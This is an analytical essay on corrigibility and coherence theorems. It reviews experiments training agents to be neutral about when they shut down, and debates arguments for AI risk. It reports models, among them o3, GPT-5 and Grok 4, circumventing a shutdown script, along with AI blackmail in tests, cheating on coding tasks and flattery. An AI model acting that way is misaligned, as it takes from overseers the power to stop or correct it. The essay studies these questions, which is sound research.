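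EJT argues that not interfering with the shutdown button is a complicated rule for an agent to learn, because what counts as interfering depends partly on what people want. An agent that keeps running because it has pleased its user isn't resisting shutdown, but one that keeps running because it has manipulated its user is. The length of a run is much easier to measure and reward.

### The experiments

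In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the training on simple agents that moved around a grid collecting coins. The agents learned to collect coins well and to vary the length of their runs, but the experiment used only one grid.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 unfamiliar ones. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown, often letting the agent reach a more valuable coin. The agent played each grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier attempts. For a coin of value $c$, it received

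$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1, $i$ is the number of the current attempt, $a$ is how many earlier attempts had the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of possible lengths, and $m$ is the most that the agent could have collected in a run of this length.

Dividing by $m$ keeps a long run from earning more than a short one merely because better coins are within reach. The other factor discourages the agent from repeatedly choosing the same length. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run ten times in a row. Its next reward is multiplied by about 0.59 if it chooses the long run again and by about 1.69 if it chooses the short one. Since the agent can't remember its earlier attempts, it can't alternate, and the best it can do is choose at random.

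The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins the agent collected, given the length it had chosen. Agents trained with ordinary rewards scored 0 for neutrality and 0.64 or 0.67 for usefulness, depending on the training algorithm. Agents trained with the new reward scored 0.75 or 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues hadn't expected usefulness to rise, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

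They also trained a small language model and gave it 100 chances to keep running by influencing a human overseer. A model trained with ordinary rewards took the chance 91% of the time, and the one trained with the new reward took it 47% of the time. The 47% rate is weak evidence of neutrality, since choosing at random would have produced about the same result.

A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a better test. The researchers trained two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 multiple-choice questions about tasks such as writing a policy memo. Each question offered a good and a bad result for both a short run and a long one. On new tasks, the probability of choosing the long run was 99.5% for Qwen and 79% for Llama before training. After training, both probabilities were within two percentage points of 50%, and the models almost never chose a bad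 result.

The researchers then asked the models 500 questions of a kind not used in training, including the one about the mayor's speech. In each question, changing the timing raised the expected score but lowered the score for both lengths.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average chance of changing the timing | 62% | 30% |
| Llama: average chance of changing the timing | 42% | 23% |
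| Qwen: questions where this was the likeliest answer | 59% | 0.6% |
| Llama: questions where this was the likeliest answer | 53% | 0% |

Random choice can't explain these results, because both models ended up well below 50%. But further tests suggest that Llama had learned something slightly different from neutrality. A neutral agent is willing to change the timing when this has no downside, and should change it when this improves the score for both lengths. Qwen behaved roughly like this, but Llama still tended to avoid changing the timing. Perhaps it had partly learned to avoid any answer that mentioned such a change.

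These results are encouraging, but they are far from showing how a powerful agent would behave if it could stop people from switching it off. The models are small, and the questions they answered stated every length, probability and score. A real agent would have to work out which of its actions affect when it shuts down. The models also still gave something up to keep running 30% of the time, so they fall well short of an agent that never does.

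### Objections

Thorstad argues that neutrality sacrifices too much. A longer run is often better because the agent can do more good in it, but an agent trained to be neutral will ignore that. Even if pressing a delay button gives it access to a thousand more coins, it will press the button only half the time. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that he'll be better off not paying tax whether or not he goes to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

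Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss. In the mayor's case the loss is half a point, from 6.5 to 6.0. Whether it's worth accepting depends on how likely the agent would otherwise be to resist shutdown. The loss is smaller if people decide how long the agent runs, since it can then do its best in that time.

Thorstad doubts that the danger is as great as the theorems suggest, because he questions another of their hypotheses. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might want to keep running but prefer to stop when asked. The request is evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying. Such an agent can have complete preferences and still shut down.

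This is a good objection to the claim that the theorems alone show that AI will resist shutdown, but it helps less if a designer isn't sure that the agent cares about people's wishes. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that is uncertain about its goal but knows that the goal is to maximise people's internal satisfaction. It would listen to evidence about which drugs work best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. Thornley offers neutrality as a backup for cases like this, where training has given the agent the wrong goals.

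Neutrality is a useful backup only if it lasts after the agent starts work. Wentworth objected to Petersen that an agent with a plan acts as if its preferences were complete. Suppose an agent randomly picks a plan that takes a week. If it then protects the plan, it will resist anyone who tries to stop it on Wednesday. An agent that stays neutral won't, because protecting the plan would take resources and only make a full week more likely. The multiple-choice tests don't show whether an agent would stay neutral once it has started work.

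Petersen proved that an agent's earlier choices can't close every gap between entirely separate groups of options. This is somewhat reassuring, because runs of different lengths are separate groups by design. But the proof doesn't cover further training. Ordinary rewards produced agents with no neutrality, so a developer who kept training a neutral agent with them might well remove its neutrality.

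Critics also argue that anyone who can build a capable agent with gaps can build a similar one without them, probably more easily. This seems right, and it suggests that agents with gaps will be rare unless developers deliberately build them, but it doesn't show that developers can't build them.

Even a perfectly neutral agent would solve only a small part of the alignment problem. Soares and colleagues also wanted agents that don't deceive their makers, that repair broken safety measures, and that make sure any new agents they build can be corrected too. A neutral agent with bad goals pursues them until someone notices and presses the button. It may also share a fault with Armstrong's agent. If making the diggers respond to the button takes resources, and the only benefit is that they would stop sooner, a neutral agent has no reason to do it.

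### What to expect from ordinary training

Without completeness, the theorems no longer show that a useful agent must often care when it shuts down. Designers can therefore try to build one that doesn't care. They had little reason to try while they believed that capable agents must have complete preferences. But this is no reason to expect ordinary training to produce such agents. Qwen, for example, almost always chose the longer run before its special training.

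Thorstad describes more direct evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a script to shut them down. Three of the most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown and kept answering 88% to 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

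Some of this resistance came from unclear instructions. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to comply. Thorstad adds that none of the tasks involved serious harm, so the results are little evidence of how a model would behave in a catastrophe. They are evidence that some models trained in the ordinary way will work around a shutdown to finish a task. If someone's worry rests on such behaviour rather than on a theorem, the fact that completeness is optional gives them no reason to drop it.

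## When defenders replace the theorem with another argument

When a theorem does not apply, its defenders can usually offer another argument. They can point to models that work around a shutdown if the completeness assumption fails, or return to Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments if the power-seeking theorems don't apply. If people stay equally worried whichever argument fails, a critic may suspect that none of the arguments was ever the reason for the worry.

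Suppose a man is sure his neighbour steals his parcels, because one went missing while she was at home. When the courier finds it at the depot, the man says instead that she looked guilty when he asked her about it. When he learns she had just had bad news, he says her hall is full of boxes. He may still be right, but nobody who has watched him would treat his confidence as evidence of theft.

Suppose a woman is 80% confident of some claim about AI, or odds of 4 to 1, and cites three independent arguments that each doubled her odds. Her confidence should drop to 67% if one of them fails, to 50% if two fail, and to 33% if all three fail. If she still says 80%, either the arguments never affected her confidence or she has a reason she hasn't given. If she has learned something new in the meantime, she should be able to say what it was.

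This objection is about her reliability, and her stubbornness is not evidence that AI is safe. The objection is also harder to apply to a group. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) identifies at least six serious arguments for making AI safety a priority, and someone could accept any one of them without the others. A critic who notices that "the AI safety community" has kept its conclusion while its arguments changed may be hearing different people make different arguments.

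### How the arguments changed after *Superintelligence*

*A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019) traced one such change. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had assumed that AI would probably become far more capable in a sudden jump, and several steps of its argument depended on this jump. The jump would let a single system get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else, and it would leave people no time to fix the system's goals by trial and error. It also explained how a system could hide bad goals until it was strong enough to act on them, because without a jump, weaker systems would presumably try the same thing first and get caught.

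The assumed jump in AI capabilities isn't a theorem, but it makes a good test case because many people later dropped it. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that misaligned AI could still cause human values to lose their influence gradually, though they left open whether this would count as an existential catastrophe. Others turned to AI misuse, wars between great powers, or competition that erodes what we value. None of these risks depends on a jump, but Adamczewski thought they would rarely be existential in scale. He also found that people had worked out the newer arguments in less detail.

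The original argument concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely, but some of the newer ones support a milder conclusion. Defenders still recommend giving AI priority, and people who follow that recommendation should check that they still accept a reason for it. A donor who gave money because she thought extinction was likely might not have given it to make a war slightly less likely.

The same assumption comes up in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview about Bostrom's case. Garfinkel discusses the picture of AI as a "brain in a box" and what follows if progress is smooth instead. Smooth progress would give people more chances to notice a fault while the systems with it are still weak.

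Readers of Adamczewski's essay had several answers to this. One said that noticing a fault doesn't mean anyone will fix it, because a slightly misaligned system may still be useful enough to keep. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents while countries argued about what to do. A third thought that many people who worried about a jump had always considered it unlikely, but likely enough to prepare for. If so, they could come to doubt the jump more without changing their priorities much. These answers are reasonable because each makes a claim that someone could dispute. The last is the weakest, since nobody had counted how many people held that view.

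### What people claimed for the coherence theorems

For coherence, we can check what people wrote in the quotations at the end of EJT's post. In 2007 Omohundro claimed that an agent can be free of vulnerabilities only if its preferences fit a utility function and it maximises expected utility. He used the theorem as a premise and offered his own proof of it.

Thornley finds two mistakes in Omohundro's proof. Omohundro overlooked completeness, so he confused having no cycles with being transitive and assumed that any transitive ranking puts all the options in a single order. He also overlooked continuity and relied on a 1987 paper by Green that assumes every axiom except independence. If Thornley is right, the proof itself is flawed, in addition to any doubt about whether it applies to real systems.

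Yudkowsky's position is harder to determine. His Arbital essay says that if behaviour doesn't fit expected utility, we "ought to be able to show that it corresponds to a dominated strategy", which is the claim Thornley denies. But he also admits in the essay that he doesn't know "even 5% of the variants" of the theorems, and he promises only to help readers start to see the reasoning behind expected utility.

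In a later discussion with Ngo, he complained about people who look up a theorem, find that it assumes infinitely many choices, and ask how it is relevant. He would rather they worked through a few dozen examples of agents whose choices supposedly violate expected utility, finding a way to pump money out of each one. On this account, the theorems point to a deeper pattern, and no single theorem is essential.

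This is a reasonable way to use theorems, but it doesn't save the claim about completeness. Besides the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Wald, people often cite Savage's theorem, which derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences instead of assuming them, and Cox's theorem, which is only about degrees of belief. As Thornley points out, none of these shows that an agent with incomplete preferences will lose anything, so adding more theorems of the same kind doesn't help. The exercises don't help either, because the program that can't rank Lisbon against the Alps is one of them, and nobody can pump money out of it as long as it follows Thornley's policy.

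The list of quotations also includes Shah and Grace, who both repeated the standard claim about dominated strategies in posts that questioned or limited what follows from it. So being on the list doesn't show that a person's worry about AI rested on the theorem. Bales is careful about this in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, describing the argument he examines only as "inspired by" Omohundro and Yudkowsky.

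Habryka objected that hardly any of the quoted authors believed coherence arguments *prove* that every sufficiently advanced AI will be an expected-utility maximiser. He wrote that it is easy to imagine a very powerful AI whose preferences are consistent except about one tiny thing that never comes up. Grace had added that the situations in which an agent loses out "may not arise".

Thornley answered that he was attacking only the weaker claim that an agent would pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation if it isn't an expected-utility maximiser. Omohundro and Yudkowsky both wrote something close to this, so the quotations support him. Habryka seems right that few people made the stronger claim.

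Another commenter explained why the weaker claim matters. Someone clever enough to bring about the odd situation could exploit Habryka's imaginary AI. A defender can therefore still predict that a smart AI will have no faults that we could find and exploit. But an agent that keeps its preferential gaps and follows a good policy isn't exploitable even in principle, so the defender can't use the threat of exploitation to predict that its gaps will close.

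Shah objected on different grounds, in a discussion on another forum. He argued that no description of a theorem in plain English lists every condition, and gave a small theorem of his own as an example. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and nobody can money-pump it. Then its preferences are transitive. Shah pointed out that the theorem assumes completeness without mentioning it, because the agent has a price for every move. (Thornley replied that the theorem rules out only cycles.)

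Shah is right that authors have to leave things out, but they should mention any condition that readers might reject, such as completeness. He said he would have had much more sympathy with a request to highlight it. More importantly, he and EJT agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish AI risk, because someone also has to argue that AI will be goal-directed, and that there are plausible arguments for this that don't use coherence.

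### Yudkowsky and Soares's book and the charge of untestability

In the online *Resources for Chapter 3* of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building AI that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to produce AI that wants things. By wanting, they mean reliably steering towards certain outcomes and adapting when something gets in the way. Their claim is nearly the same as the premise that some AI systems will be goal-directed. They support it by appealing to what capable systems have to do, without mentioning axioms or utilities.

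Yudkowsky and Soares's critics also describe the book's main argument without coherence theorems. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say the argument is that current training methods will give AI preferences very different from ours, much as evolution unpredictably produced people who enjoy ice cream. Once such AI is more powerful than we are, the argument goes, it will kill everyone as a side effect of getting what it wants. So the central case seems not to need the theorems. This is only weak evidence about why Yudkowsky and Soares believe it, since a popular book would probably leave out theorems anyway.

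Barnett and his co-authors, who founded the AI company Mechanize, say that this argument is untestable. They have a stake in the question, since they report that critics say their work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about systems earlier than a hostile superintelligence, and don't demand that anyone produce one. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat every new observation as compatible with what the two had always said.

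The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI models, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are all human faults and not signs of alien motives. Yudkowsky and Soares discount friendly behaviour because companies train models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies is planning to poison the office.

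Their claim that the theory is untestable doesn't quite fit the rest of their essay. They also write that the theory would most naturally predict that we would catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, which we rarely if ever do. If the theory predicts that, it is testable, and the evidence so far counts against it.

They have a stronger complaint, which is that Yudkowsky and Soares count only the bad behaviour. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of seeming friendly if AI is easy to make nice, and a 90% chance if it isn't. A model that behaves badly then multiplies the odds that AI is hard to make nice by 10, while one that seems friendly multiplies them by about 0.91. So it can be right to pay more attention to bad behaviour, but friendly behaviour is still evidence that AI is easy to make nice. Ten friendly models would reduce the odds to about 39% of what they were if the models were independent.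 Companies train their models in similar ways, though, so the real reduction should be smaller.

One commenter replied that many arguments for AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. This is a fair reply, but it means that the behaviour of today's models, good or bad, can't count as evidence for either side. Anyone who gives this reply should also say what level of capability would make a difference. Another commenter pointed out that preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims could also cause a disaster. That seems a good answer to the point about human faults.

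### Looking for overcorrection in print

Clear published examples of overcorrection are hard to find. Thorstad, for instance, criticises the power-seeking theorems but examines the informal argument separately. The most promising candidate is Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), which links to Thornley's post. She argues against a moratorium on AI research and lists several "actively misleading ways of thinking" that early theorists spread, including the idea that AI systems will be "rigid utility maximizing consequentialists".

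A commenter, RobertM, objected that the posts Belrose cites for this claim don't support it. One of them, by Shah, discusses whether coherence theorems *require* a superintelligent AI to be goal-directed. RobertM noted that Shah still thought people were likely to build goal-directed agents. If Belrose meant that AI won't be anything like a utility maximiser, she went further than her sources. But she may have meant only that it is misleading to present utility-maximising AI as inevitable, and Shah's post does support that.

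In either case, she doesn't infer from the failure of a theorem that AI is safe. In the comments she puts the existential risk from a technical failure of alignment at 1–2% and gives separate reasons for optimism. One is that developers can read and change everything inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a brain. Another is that training on human feedback has turned hard-to-control language models into helpful assistants. These reasons may be good or bad, but they are the kind of positive evidence a critic needs.

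Another reader, Rafael Harth, thought Belrose had made a similar mistake about research. Belrose writes that theorists at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, have admitted that their efforts failed. Harth replied that the failure is not strong evidence that they were wrong about how hard alignment is, because they would probably have failed even if they were right. But Belrose's main point was that research goes badly when nobody can test it on real systems, and the failure does support that.

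Grace's impression of Shah's readers suggests that people may overcorrect mostly in conversation. Defenders who accuse a published critic of overcorrecting should quote the sentence in which the critic draws the inference.

### What a good replacement needs

In the comments on Belrose's essay, Steven Byrnes replaced the argument about utility maximisers with a different one. An AI might want something to happen in the future and make long-term plans to bring it about, the way some prisoners want to escape or Elon Musk wants to go to Mars. Byrnes expects such systems to appear sooner or later, partly because smart people have been trying to build them since the field began. If the systems are also very competent, he argues, they will seek power much as utility maximisers would. Byrnes himself was mildly against a pause.

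A replacement argument should be specific enough that it could turn out to be wrong. Byrnes's nearly meets this standard, since it would be wrong if developers lost interest in such systems or if very competent planners turned out not to seek power. But "sooner or later" has no deadline, so the argument would be better if it gave a date or described the systems in which we should see power-seeking first.

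The replacement argument should also support the same premise, and strongly enough. Byrnes's argument does this for the premise that *some* systems will be goal-directed, though it couldn't show that all capable systems must be. Belrose accuses defenders of blurring this kind of difference when they discuss the orthogonality thesis. She says they defend the weak claim that any combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, then act as if they had shown that the two will be unrelated in the systems people actually build. RobertM denied this, but then argued that goals favourable to us are a tiny part of an enormous space. A later commenter pointed out that this is a claim about probability, which the weak claim doesn't support.

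A replacement argument must not rely on the theorem it replaces. One commenter on Thornley's post accepted that advanced AI doesn't have to maximise expected utility, but suggested that maximisers are a simple and natural kind of agent, so people who try to build the most powerful agent they can will probably get something close to one. He added that the intuition people had built on the theorems was correct. If the theorems are the only source of this intuition, appealing to it still relies on them.

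Simplicity could be a separate reason, but it needs its own evidence. Another commenter thought complete preferences were a narrow target. Of the 29 transitive rankings of three options, allowing both ties and gaps, 13 are complete. With five options, only 541 of 6,942 are complete, or about 8%. But such counts are a poor guide to what training produces, as the network that learned to add showed. Testing trained models for preferential gaps would be more useful.

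Finally, the defender should lower her confidence by as much as the theorem had raised it. Byrnes accepts that some conclusions about rigid maximisers may not carry over to more realistic systems. Grace, who argues from a pressure towards coherence instead of the proof, admits that the pressure may be very weak. A defender who says her confidence hasn't changed implies that the theorem was never part of her case, and she should explain why she cited it.
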